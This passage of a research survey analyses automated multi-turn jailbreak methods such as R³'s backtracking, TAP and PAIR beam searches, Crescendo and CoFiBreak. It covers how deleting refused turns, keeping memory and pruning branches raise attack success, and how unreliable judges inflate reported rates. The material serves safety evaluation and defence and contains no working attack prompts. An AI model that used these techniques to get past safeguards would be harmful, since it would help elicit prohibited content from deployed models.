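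The conclusion that rejecting without remembering is no better than not rejecting at all is harder to support. It relies on comparing the last two rows, but the version without rejection still has its summary, so the rows differ in memory as well as deletion. A test with neither deletion nor memory would settle the question, but it is missing. Deletion and memory might each help on their own, and the table would look the same.

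The percentages are also less precise than they look. The 51.1% is the plain average of 60.0% on 15 tasks against Llama 3 8B and 42.2% on 90 tasks against GPT-4o. One task in the smaller set moves the average by 3.3 points, more than the whole gap between the summary and explicit feedback. The table is therefore little evidence that the summary works better than simply passing on the judge's explanation, although it used slightly fewer tokens. The 15-point gap between full R³ and the no-memory version is more convincing, but Novikova and colleagues don't report how it divides between the two sets. (Their discussion puts the gap at 20 points, which does not match the table.)

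If the memory effect is real, it matters for the beam searches too. When TAP prunes a branch, it also deletes the branch's record, so the attacker can't learn from the failure. R³'s results suggest that sharing failures between branches, as *Tempest* shares partial successes, could be useful, but Novikova and colleagues tested the effect only within one conversation. R³ clears its summary at every restart, which keeps the five runs of ASR@5 separate but lets a later run repeat an earlier run's mistakes.

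### How far the R³ results reach

In the original Crescendo paper, the attacker's history keeps each refused question and marks it as refused. PyRIT also stores the refused text for use in the next attempt. Novikova and colleagues, however, describe Crescendo as keeping no record of the exchanges it deletes. They wrote their own prompts for Crescendo, so their comparison may be with a weaker version than the published one.

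The results do suggest a weak baseline. The R³ team's Crescendo reached at most 12.2% against GPT-4o on 90 behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set, with five runs per behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' version reached 67.3% on 159 HarmBench behaviours in a single run of at most ten messages, counting an attack as successful only when three judges agreed. That is also well above the 42.2% that R³ reached against GPT-4o. The two teams used different attackers, judges and selections of behaviours, so memory can't explain the whole gap. Still, R³'s lead over Crescendo may be due more to the weak baseline than to R³'s method.

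All the R³ figures depend on one judge, CompassJudge-32B, which produces the risk score and the success verdict in the same call. The two can disagree. In one published example, the verdict was success but the risk score was only 35. In the *Representation Engineering* study, the automated scorers also did not always match the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers ran five of the attacks by hand.

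The attackers were two Mistral models from February 2024, and the six targets were Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, also from 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that retrying after refusals still works to some extent on models from 2025, but they didn't test R³'s memory, so it is unknown whether the memory adds 12 points against a current target.

### Where the retries go

Novikova and colleagues also found that R³ rejected 49 to 50% of the messages it sent, depending on the target. That figure mostly reflects the limits of the search, since a run that uses all ten turns and all ten retries sends 20 messages and deletes ten, however resistant the target is.

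Between 68% and 94% of multi-turn runs used up their retries, and only 15 to 21% of rejections were followed directly by an exchange that R³ kept. In a run with ten rejections, that is about two kept exchanges, one of which may be automatic because R³ keeps whatever comes after the tenth rejection, regardless of its score.

A typical run therefore gets stuck at one or two points, uses its retries there, and finishes as an ordinary conversation. Novikova and colleagues describe this as limited rejection sampling (drawing attempts and discarding those that fail a test) with memory. The 20 messages explore a few positions in one conversation, all following from the same opening, so a failed run gives little evidence of how the target would respond to a different approach.

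### Who holds the history

Backtracking works only where the tester's program supplies the history with every call. Promptfoo, a commercial testing tool, does this by default and has a separate "stateful" setting, according to its *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* documentation. If the target's server keeps the conversation instead and doesn't allow edits, the tester can only continue or restart.

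A success rate from a backtracking search applies to a model used through an interface that lets the attacker delete turns from the history. The closest measurement of the same model without deletion is R³ without rejection, which keeps refusals in the history and has an ASR@5 of 35.6%, compared with 51.1% with rejection.

Novikova and colleagues therefore propose that the provider keep its own record of refused and abandoned exchanges, or a short summary of them, and make it available to the model or to a separate monitor. The tester could still delete an exchange from the conversation, but not from this record. The provider already has the necessary information, since its model answered every message that the tester later deleted.

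A provider has difficulty connecting the calls because when a program deletes an exchange and sends a new message, the provider receives a conversation that looks like any other. The provider could look for calls from the same account that share the same opening turns, but an attacker could spread the calls over several accounts. A monitor that treated every refusal as a warning sign would also flag many ordinary users who rephrase a question after a refusal, often because the refusal was a mistake.

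Novikova and colleagues did not test the defence. Their version without rejection roughly indicates its effect, since the target's own refusals stay in view, but the attacker in that test had no reason to work around them. The obvious way for an attacker to get around such a record is to restart. Ten fresh runs raised Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4 from 56% to 98%, and a record that covers only one conversation would not prevent that gain.

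## How well does the judge's score tell a promising branch from a dead end?

Every search described so far uses a judge to decide whether a reply is a success, which ends the search and counts towards the ASR. The judge also scores the replies that fall short, and the search uses those scores to choose which branches to keep, which exchanges to delete and what feedback to give the attacker. Many designs use one model for both. In TAP, the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search, and lower scores are used to rank the branches. R³ gets its success verdict and its risk score from the same call.

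Testing whether an attack succeeded and guiding a search need different kinds of accuracy. A success test concerns a reply that already exists, so a person can read it and check the verdict. Choosing which five of 20 conversations to keep in a beam search requires a forecast of which ones would end in a violation if the attacker continued. In the earlier formula for a conversation's value, the judge's score is only the first term, r(s), and the forecast is everything after it.

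The judges in these searches mostly lack the information to predict whether a branch will succeed. R³'s judge receives only the task and the latest reply. Its instructions tell it to score how much dangerous detail the reply contains, from generic remarks to explicit, prohibited content. Two branches that end in the same reply therefore get the same score, even if that reply came after four cooperative answers in one branch and two refusals in the other.

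### What a real forecast costs

BOA, the system in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026), searches within a single reply. It builds the target's answer token by token, looking for less likely wordings that violate the policy. One version of its judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is a violation, and another returns graded scores to guide the search. To rank an unfinished answer, BOA samples about ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, scores each one, and averages the scores. This average is a forecast because it depends on what tends to come next.

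Against Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found violations on 24.2% of 128 prompts, while random sampling that processed the same number of tokens found them on 11.7%. Against Vicuna, which is easy to attack, BOA raised the rate only from 91.4% to 95.3%. The forecast may not account for all of the gain, because BOA also samples the first 20 tokens evenly from the allowed tokens instead of following the model's probabilities, which steers it away from the usual refusals. Lin and colleagues do not test the two features separately.

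BOA needs the target's token probabilities, which a tester who sees only text doesn't have. The tester could instead play each branch forward a few times before ranking it. The earlier beam, with four alternatives per conversation, a width of 5 and five turns, uses 80 queries and has to rank 16, 20 and 20 replies at turns two, three and four. Trying three one-turn continuations of each reply would take 168 more queries, roughly tripling the total to look only one turn ahead. This explains why searches use the current reply's score as a substitute, since it needs no extra queries to the target.

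### R³'s test of the score

Novikova and colleagues tested how well the judge's score predicts later success, using the logs of R³ with its stronger attacker. For each turn, they compared the score with whether the run succeeded at a later turn. If the score predicted later success, the share of runs that go on to succeed should rise from each score band to the next. It did not rise steadily for any combination of target and task set.

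On HarmBench, moving out of the lowest band (0 to 20) multiplied the chance of later success by 2 to 5, but higher bands added little. In most combinations, the chance of later success after a turn in the 80 to 100 band was below the average for all runs.

They also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random turn from a run that later succeeded scores higher than a random turn from a run that did not, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. R³'s score reached 0.59 to 0.70 on HarmBench, depending on the target, and about 0.5 on the 15 tasks from the Crescendo paper. Even on HarmBench, a search that chose the higher-scoring of two such turns would pick the wrong one 30 to 41 times in 100.

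These figures may still overstate how useful the score is for pruning. A beam compares branches that pursue the same behaviour, while an AUC over all turns also compares turns from different behaviours. On an easy behaviour, replies score higher and runs succeed more often. The score can therefore correctly rank an easy behaviour above a hard one without helping to choose between two branches that pursue the same behaviour. Novikova and colleagues do not report the AUC within single behaviours.

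The score is most misleading at the top of the scale. Runs that reached the 80 to 100 band without a success verdict went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs whose best score was between 40 and 60. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007) in a test that accounts for several runs sharing a task. The proposed explanation is that R³'s best-so-far rule makes runs stall after a high score.

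That rule can't be the whole explanation. Both groups of runs spent nearly all their remaining queries without raising their best score, and R³ checks for success before it applies the rule, so a successful reply counts however high the standing score is. The kind of reply in the top band may matter more. The analysis leaves out successful turns, so the top band contains replies that the judge rated as nearly or fully unsafe but not as completing the task. Some of these could be harmful answers to a different question. In the failed runs Novikova and colleagues describe, the attacker kept changing the subject and recorded the new subject in its notes as the productive direction. Such a run can score well while moving away from its goal.

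The paper gives several caveats of its own:

- The score and the success verdict are not independent, which is why the analysis excludes the successful turns.
- The data cover only the turns that R³ visited, and its own rule selected them. The score might forecast better or worse in a search that kept other branches, and the estimates include no correction for this.
- Turns from the same run resemble each other, so a simple test would overstate the certainty of the results. The paper uses mixed-effects models, which allow for such grouping.

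Timing may also be a problem. If a search keeps only rising scores, high scores will tend to come late in a run, when few queries are left, and having few queries left would by itself lower the chance of later success.

This is a single test with one judge and targets from 2024, so the result may not generalise. It does suggest that the score is good for detecting whether the target has begun to engage with the task, but that small differences above that point are weak grounds for discarding a branch. Crescendo's refusal check already uses only the distinction between engaging and refusing. Similarly, *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, penalises individual turns that draw a refusal and does not grade the rest.

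An earlier result from Zhang and colleagues fits less well. They improved on Crescendo with a combination that included X-Teaming's best-so-far rule, which does use the finer grades, but they also changed the rewriting method. Their judge has only five grades, so each step up may mean more than a few points would on a 100-point scale.

### A ranking that cannot rank

If the finer grades carry little information, a search should work about as well without them. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's 1-to-10 scale with a two-value score in an appendix experiment. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the two-value score had a success rate of 86% with a mean of 23.4 queries, compared with 84% and 22.5 queries for the full scale. The difference in success rate is one request out of 50.

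In this appendix test, if the higher of the two values ends the search, as a 10 does in the standard version, every surviving branch has the same score, and the step that keeps the ten best branches has to choose arbitrarily. That makes this the closest available test of random selection, which was missing from the main ablation. It did no worse than ranking, even though the attacker's record of past attempts no longer contained graded scores.

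However, the binary version ran only against GPT-4 Turbo, which was an easy target for TAP. The first two rounds use up to 20 queries, so a search that ends after about 23 has rarely involved choosing between many branches. Against a resistant target, pruning would continue for up to ten rounds, and a good ranking would have more chances to help.

### How searching harder inflates the success rate

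An inaccurate guide wastes queries, but an inaccurate success test changes the result. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and a search draws 40 replies from a target that never violates its policy. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The tester would report an ASR of about 55% for a target with a true rate of zero. The figure depends heavily on how many replies the judge scores:

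| Replies judged per behaviour | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 87% |

A search that sends 40 messages would therefore look three times as strong as one that sends 10, even if neither ever succeeded. The score is still inflated when some attacks do succeed. If the search breaks the target on 10% of behaviours and the other 90% carry the same 55% risk of a false positive, the reported ASR is about 60%. Each extra query increases this error because the search stops only when the judge reports a success, whereas most measurement errors shrink as a tester collects more data.

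The weakest assumption here is that the judge's errors are independent from one reply to the next. If they depended entirely on the behaviour, so that the judge wrongly flagged every reply on 2% of behaviours and none on the rest, false successes would add at most two percentage points to the ASR, whatever the budget. Real judges are somewhere between these two extremes.

The search also favours replies that the judge overrates, because TAP instructs the attacker to maximise the judge's score and pruning keeps the highest-scoring branches. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary replies may therefore understate the rate among the replies on which a search ends.

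*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much judge errors can affect comparisons between attacks. One of its attacks, Best-of-N, samples many attempts and counts a success if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before a correction for judge precision (the share of flagged replies that are real violations) and the lowest after it. The correction multiplies the ASR by the precision, which treats each success as if it rested on a single flagged reply. That is too harsh where the judge flagged several replies on the same behaviour, since at least one of them is then more likely to be a real violation. Even so, the change in ranking shows that the uncorrected order was unreliable.

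Mehrotra and colleagues checked the final replies from TAP and PAIR themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. The automatic verdicts in the table come from GPT-4.

| Target | TAP, GPT-4's verdict | TAP, human verdict | PAIR, GPT-4's verdict | PAIR, human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 24% | 22% |

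TAP still leads PAIR on all three targets after the correction, so its advantage is real. But the lead falls from 30 points to 14 on GPT-4 and from 36 to 20 on Claude 3 Opus, while on GPT-4o it grows from 16 to 26. Because the correction can shrink or widen the lead, there is reason to check each comparison by hand instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

### Three judges on the same conversations

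Zhang and colleagues' framework, MT-JailBench, divides every attack into five modules, so the judge is separate from the strategy, the method of writing messages, the method of rewriting failed ones, and the control rule. All the experiments use Qwen-2.5-32B as the attacker model and the same 159 HarmBench behaviours. In these experiments, the ranking of attacks changes with the budget.

To test the judges, they ran five attacks with settings based on the original papers and measured each attack's success rate with its own judge. They then counted a success only if three judges agreed. Two of these judges give yes-or-no verdicts. They come from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, an attack that starts with a harmless request and escalates in small steps. The third scores on a five-point scale and comes from X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, which builds its conversations around people and things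 related to the harmful topic. All three judges run on GPT-4o and differ only in their instructions.

| Attack | Type of judge | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | five-point | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| Chain of Attack | yes or no | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| ActorBreaker | five-point | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
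| Foot-in-the-Door | yes or no | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | five-point | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |

The two columns for each target differ only in the counting rule, but the conclusions change substantially. By its own judge, Chain of Attack is the strongest attack on both targets and appears to break GPT-5 on four out of five behaviours. With all three judges, X-Teaming is the strongest on both, and Chain of Attack succeeds on about one in five behaviours against GPT-5. Foot-in-the-Door drops from third place to last on GPT-4o.

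The judges' instructions explain some of the gap. One example in the instructions for Chain of Attack's judge counts a reply as a success even though it declines the request, then offers related information with a warning that such acts are illegal. The five-point judge would probably give many such replies an intermediate score. The two yes-or-no judges usually give similar success rates, but on Foot-in-the-Door's conversations, Chain of Attack's judge gave less than half the rate that Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can overfit to it and inflate its results.

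Requiring agreement among the three judges risks undercounting. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated judges would be, because they all run on the same model and probably share some mistakes.

### When the judge inside the loop is wrong

Judging the conversations again afterwards can remove false successes, but it can't show what the search would have found if it had not stopped at them. Mehrotra and colleagues measured this effect by running TAP with different models in the evaluator's role. GPT-4 made the final count in every case. The target was GPT-4 Turbo:

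| Evaluator guiding the search | Success rate by GPT-4's count | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 4.4 |
| Check for refusal phrases | 4% | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard | 26% | 78.7 |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator, the success rate fell from 84% to 4% because the evaluator kept marking unsuccessful replies as successes, so most searches must have ended in the first round or two. The phrase check, which counts any reply as a success unless it contains wording such as "sorry" or "illegal", failed in the same way. By either evaluator's own labels, nearly every request would probably have counted as a success.

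The same mistake can therefore raise or lower a reported ASR. If a lenient judge both guides the search and makes the final count, its false successes inflate the ASR. If a stricter judge makes the final count, the ASR falls below what the search could have reached, because the lenient judge ended the search too soon. A reader who knows only the final judge cannot tell whether a low ASR reflects a robust target or a search that stopped after four queries.

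Llama Guard, a classifier Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe, failed differently. TAP gave it each reply without the request, so it could not check whether the reply answered the request. The search also ran without the off-topic check. This version sent far more queries than the standard one and still found fewer violations, but the results don't show how much of the drop came from the missing check.

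Training an attacker raises a similar problem. *Not All Turns Matter* uses the HarmBench classifier both to reward the attacker during training and to judge its final success. If the classifier has a blind spot, training rewards the attacker for finding it, and the final test counts the result as a success. A second judge not used in training would catch some of these cases.

### Disturbing the feedback on purpose

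A defender can exploit the search's dependence on its judge. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) place a small rewriting model between the target and the user. It rewords each reply to keep the meaning the same but make an automatic judge likely to score the reply as more harmful. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other. If the check fails, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

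The rewriter was trained on sets of replies that had the same meaning but different scores from Llama Guard. It first learned to turn the lower-scoring versions into the higher-scoring ones, and in a second stage it learned to prefer the highest-scoring of several rewrites.

The rewriter also worked on judges that were not used in its training. With GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges, and three scoring scales for each, between 45% and 70% of rewrites passed the meaning check and raised the score. This result is useful even to a tester who never faces the defence, because it shows that a judge's score can depend on wording as well as content. A search can therefore prune one branch and keep another when their replies contain the same information.

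The defence cut the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best conventional defence in the comparison, a classifier that blocks unsafe turns, cut it only to 40.4%. X-Teaming held up best, with its success rate falling from 73.0% to 17.0%. The defence also weakened searches that rewrite a single prompt, cutting PAIR's success rate from 64.0% to 30.0% and TAP's from 80.2% to 36.0%.

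Gong and colleagues measure success on the target's original reply at the point where the attack ends, because scores on the rewritten replies would be unreliable. The 8.6% is low because the attacks relied on bad information from their judges. The target was the same GPT-4o with and without the defence, so it had not learned to refuse more. A tester who relied on the attacker's own judge might see a high success rate, most of it false, while one who checked the original replies would see a low rate and might mistakenly credit the model's safety training.

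Much of the effect remains even when false successes can't end the attack early. When X-Teaming was allowed to continue after a top score, its success rate under the defence rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, still well below 73.0%. The remaining loss must come from bad guidance. R³ found that most of the scale carries little information, which may seem inconsistent with this result. Both findings could hold if raising the scores of harmless replies removes the one distinction that R³'s data support, between a target that has begun to engage and one that hasn't. No experiment has tested this directly.

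In further tests, the attacker could not easily undo the damage. Warning the judge that replies might be reworded made little difference, and X-Teaming's rate under the defence stayed at 17.0%. A version of the rewriter trained to lower scores also worked, though less well, leaving X-Teaming at 34.8%. That figure may be too low, because the search can move past a harmful reply that receives a low score, and a check of only the final reply would then miss a violation that the user had already received.

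The protection also depends on the attacker's judge. On a four-point scale, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4. Attackers with newer judges may therefore recover much of what they lose.

The defence has drawbacks for ordinary users, who also receive the rewritten replies. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. Gong and colleagues point out that MT-Bench uses a language model as its judge, so the rewriter's effect on judges may explain some of the fall. Accuracy on a test of following exact instructions hardly changed. Each rewrite also adds delay.

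They expect the defence to fail against an attacker who perfects a prompt on another model and then sends it once, because there is no feedback loop for the defence to disrupt. A person who reads the replies could also get round it, because the rewriting is meant to leave their content unchanged.

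## How does keeping only the top-scoring branches narrow the strategies tried?

A beam search discards most of the branches it generates and keeps those that a judge scores highest, but these scores may poorly predict which branches would succeed. Discarding branches may have little effect on attack success rate (ASR), because an attack succeeds if any one surviving branch does. It could reduce strategy coverage more, because there are several reasons to expect the surviving branches to resemble each other. Strategy coverage is the number of distinct strategies among the attacks tried or among those that succeeded.

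### Strategies that start slowly

Suppose an attacker has two ways to elicit the same behaviour. If the search ran both for five turns, the judge would score the target's replies as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Approach | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

A greedy beam that keeps only one branch compares scores of 3 and 0 after the first turn and prunes the slow approach. It then uses four more queries on a conversation that never scores above 4, and the tester records a failure. The slow approach would have succeeded at turn five, but the results don't show this because the search never continued it. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026), which covers similar searches over a model's reasoning steps, notes that a beam search cannot reconsider a branch after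 pruning it.

A wider beam can still drop every slow conversation, because the number of higher-scoring quick ones also grows each turn. Suppose the attacker writes four openings, three quick and one slow, then four continuations of every open conversation at each turn. Each conversation's score depends only on its approach and the turn. After turn two there are 16 conversations, 12 quick ones that score 4 and four slow ones that score 1. Beams of width 5 and 10 both keep only quick ones. Without pruning, there would be 64 conversations after turn three, 48 quick ones scoring 4 and 16 slow ones scoring 3. Keeping even one slow conversation until turn four, when its score of 7 puts it in front, therefore takes a width of 49. That search can send 476 queries, compared with 80 for a width of 5.

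Ranking by total score, as Zhou and Arel do in *Tempest*, is worse for the slow approach. After four turns, one turn before it succeeds, its total is 11 and the quick approach's is 15. The search would need a width of 193 to keep the slow approach.

Some real attacks probably do start slowly. Crescendo opens with innocent questions, and a judge that measures harm should score the answers at or near zero. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that writes all its messages before the conversation starts and is rewarded only for the target's last reply, so earlier replies could all score zero without lowering its reward. With one attempt per request, it succeeded on an average of 80.1% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, across three targets. In a test with a smaller attacker, the success rate rose with the number of turns allowed, up to seven,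 and fell at ten. However, Feng and colleagues don't report a score for each turn, and they say that in many cases the target would have complied earlier, making the remaining turns redundant.

A tester who wants a single success can reasonably prune branches that score zero, because R³'s logs suggest that a target that has begun to engage is more likely to comply later. But this pruning reduces coverage systematically, because on every behaviour it removes the approaches that need several harmless turns to build up.

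### Survivors with a common ancestor

Pruning narrows a beam even when no branch is better than any other. With TAP's branching factor of 4 and width of 10, a full round turns ten prompts into 40. If all 40 get the same score, as they would if the target refused everything, TAP breaks the ties arbitrarily, which one can model as keeping ten at random.

Pick any two survivors. Given the first, the second is equally likely to be any of the other 39 prompts, three of which have the same parent as the first. So the chance that the two share a parent is

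3 ÷ 39 = 1/13, or about 7.7%.

If they don't, their parents are two different members of the previous round's beam. That beam was also a random draw, so the chance that those two share a parent is again 1/13. The two lines stay separate for R rounds with probability (12/13)ᴿ. TAP's published settings allow eight rounds at full width, and

1 − (12/13)⁸ ≈ 0.47.

After eight rounds, 47% of pairs of branches therefore descend from the same one of the ten starting prompts. On average, the beam is about as concentrated as if two starting prompts had five descendants each and the other eight had none. Biologists call the same effect genetic drift when family lines in a small population die out by chance, even though none has an advantage.

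With branching factor b and width w, the chance that two surviving branches share a parent is (b − 1) ÷ (bw − 1) per round, so narrow beams lose variety faster. The chance is 3/19, or about 16%, at a width of 5 and a branching factor of 4, and 20% at PyRIT's defaults, a width of 3 and a branching factor of 2. Widening TAP's beam to 50 would cut the eight-round chance from 47% to 11%, but would raise the maximum number of queries from 340 to 1,484.

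The same calculation applies to conversations. In the five-turn beam with four alternatives per turn and a width of 5, two of the conversations remaining at the last turn have the same opening message 43% of the time, even if the judge's scores are pure noise. Without pruning, the figure would be about 25%, because there are only four possible openings.

Breaking ties by list order can narrow the search more than breaking them at random. If all 40 prompts tie and the program keeps the first ten the attacker wrote, it keeps all the children of the first two parents and half the children of the third. After another round of ties, all ten survivors descend from a single prompt.

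Real scores would probably also concentrate the beam more than the random model suggests. Siblings share the same earlier conversation, so their scores should tend to rise and fall together, and ranking by score would select siblings together more often than random selection does.

The attacker can still change its strategy at any rewrite, so prompts with a common ancestor may use different ones. Prompts from different ancestors can also share a strategy, as in the separate runs that Mehrotra and colleagues found to be nearly identical. The 47% therefore describes how few starting points remain, which limits variety only to the extent that the attacker keeps the strategy it inherits.

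### Passing on what worked

Zhou and Arel designed *Tempest* to share successful tactics between branches. This may reduce the range of strategies tried, because a branch that copies a tactic is no longer testing its own. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes another system that reuses its successes, by building a library of successful prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The system discovered seven strategies, but its library became concentrated in two of them, which supplied 79 of the stored examples, or about 80%.

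Training an attacker on its own successes is another way of passing on what worked. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares an attacker trained alone with one trained against a target that is learning to defend itself at the same time. A classifier assigned each attack to one of 35 tactics. The paper then calculates an effective number of strategies,

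2ᴴ, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i. Four tactics in equal use give an effective number of 4. If one of the four accounts for 85% of attacks and the others for 5% each, the effective number is only 1.8, although a plain count would still be four. The attacker trained alone had an effective number of 1.9, and the one with a moving target had 4.6. A target that keeps changing seems to stop the attacker from settling on one tactic, and the targets in the beam searches described here stay fixed.

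Neither system is a beam search, so these figures support the mechanism without indicating how strongly it acts in *Tempest*.

### Why similar wording is a poor measure

To test any of this, researchers need to measure variety. They usually turn each attack into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and average the distances between the vectors. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what affects these distances. They had a language model write prompts that each combined one of 50 AdvBench requests with a strategy, using five strategies from one published list and nine from another. They then used two embedding models to measure the similarity between pairs of prompts, where a similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

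| Strategy list | Embedding model | Same topic, same strategy | Same topic, different strategy | Different topic, same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3 | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | OpenAI | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3 | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | OpenAI | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the strategy lowers the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the topic lowers it by 0.28 to 0.37. The gap is widest in the first row, but changing the topic has the larger effect in all four. An attacker that used one strategy on 100 different topics would therefore look more varied than one that used many strategies on a single topic.

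Comparing only attacks on the same behaviour removes the effect of topic, but most of the remaining measured distance comes from wording and other details, not strategy. Two prompts with the same topic and strategy are already about 0.3 short of a perfect match, and switching strategy adds at most about 0.1 to that gap. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, reports one consequence, which is that attackers trained with a reward for diversity can collect it by rewording a few strategies.

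An experiment by Song and colleagues fits this. Their attacker earned one reward for using strategies that its other attempts underused and another for differing in content and framing. The embedding-based diversity score was much less sensitive to the strategy reward than to the content reward. Removing the strategy reward lowered the score from 0.259 to 0.235, whereas removing the content reward lowered it to 0.177.

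It also matters whether the diversity measure includes failed attacks. Song and colleagues normally gave diversity rewards only to attacks that had some success. When they dropped this condition, the diversity score rose to 0.321, but the success rate with one attempt fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. The attacker had become more varied partly by trying things that didn't work. The experiments used only 30 behaviours, so differences of a few points in success rate mean little, but this drop is large.

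### Counting strategies at equal sample sizes

The alternative is to label each attack from a list of strategies and count how many of them appear, but the result depends on the list. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents, covered all 12 strategies on its list within its first 500 successful attacks. A search that narrowed after that point would still score 12 out of 12.

Song and colleagues used seven broad strategies to guide their attacker's training, but labeled messages with a separate list of 397 fine-grained strategies from earlier work by Dabas and colleagues. For each message, a program finds the 20 closest entries on the list, and a language model picks those that apply. The model must quote at least 15 characters of the message to support each label. A strategy counts once per successful conversation, however many turns it appears in.

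A raw count would favour whichever attacker succeeds most often, since more successes offer more chances to show a rare strategy. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large sample and a small one. Their solution is rarefaction, which estimates how many species the large sample would have contained if it had been as small as the other. If an attacker has N successes, and Nᵢ of them use strategy i, the expected number of strategies among n successes drawn at random is

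E[Sₙ] = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) ÷ C(N, n)],

where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from a. The fraction is the chance that the draw misses strategy i altogether.

Suppose one search has 100 successes covering ten strategies, and another has 20 successes covering eight. The first search can still be less varied at equal sample sizes. If 91 of its successes use the same strategy and the other nine strategies appear once each, a random 20 of its successes would contain that one strategy plus, on average, 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 others. That is 2.8 strategies, compared with eight for the second search.

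Song and colleagues estimate the curve by shuffling each attacker's successes 80 times and averaging the running count. At the largest sample size shared by CoFiBreak and SEMA, CoFiBreak's attacks covered 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA's on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Rarefaction compares attackers at equal numbers of successes, so the curve does not penalise an attacker that needs ten times as many messages per success. A tester with a fixed number of queries would find far fewer strategies with that attacker. The labelling also credits a strategy for appearing in a successful conversation whether or not it helped, which favours attackers that mix several strategies, as CoFiBreak's training encourages. Some labels describe what the attacker asks for more than how it asks. For example, one covers requests for suppliers of prohibited goods,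 so an attacker can gain labels by changing what it asks for.

False successes also inflate the count of successful strategies. Feng and colleagues reran the same judge, at its least random setting, on the conversations X-Teaming had marked as successful, and it reversed its verdict on 15.1% of them. A false success adds to the count when no other success used its strategy, so the count may include strategies that never worked.

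### Different targets fail to different strategies

Covering many strategies matters more because models have different weak points. Song and colleagues found that the most common strategy in successful attacks on GPT-5-mini was a fictional setting, while on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it was asking for the content step by step. The ten most common strategies made up only 47% to 55% of the uses on each target, and much of the rest was spread over many less common strategies.

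These shares reflect how often the attacker uses each strategy as well as how often it works, so a strategy can top the list even if it seldom succeeds. The differences between targets are more informative, because Song and colleagues generated the attacks against Llama 3.1 8B and replayed them unchanged on the other models, so each target received the same mixture. Because of the replay, the results cover only strategies that transfer from a small open model. A search that adapted to Claude's replies might find others.

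The choice of attacker can change which target looks more robust. These are the success rates with ten attempts per request on AdvBench:

| Attacker | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 24.4% | 26.9% |
| Crescendo | 36.0% | 17.7% |
| CoFiBreak | 71.0% | 20.0% |

A tester with only SEMA would conclude that the two models are about equally robust, while one with only CoFiBreak would rate Claude far weaker. The attackers differ in more than their range of strategies, so the table doesn't prove that coverage explains the reversal, but it does show how much a success rate can depend on the match between attacker and target. If pruning leaves a beam with one family of strategies, its failure against a target is evidence about that family but gives little information about the others.

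### The attacker's own range

A search can also be narrow before any pruning if the attacker proposes only a few kinds of attack. Feng and colleagues found that a single trained SEMA attacker settles into a narrow style, while separate training runs arrive at noticeably different ones. They pooled attacks from 14 attackers, which differed in base model, training target or number of turns, and found an average embedding distance of 0.38 between attacks on the same HarmBench behaviour. They report 0.466 for X-Teaming and 0.288 for ActorAttack, a method similar to ActorBreaker, but don't say whether they measured those two figures themselves under the same conditions.

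Song and colleagues later compared all three methods on one metric, using a single SEMA attacker. Their numbers are lower because they halve the distances.

| Attacker | Feng and colleagues | Song and colleagues, same behaviour | Song and colleagues, all behaviours, topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 0.466 | 0.248 | 0.289 |
| 14 SEMA attackers | 0.38 | not measured | not measured |
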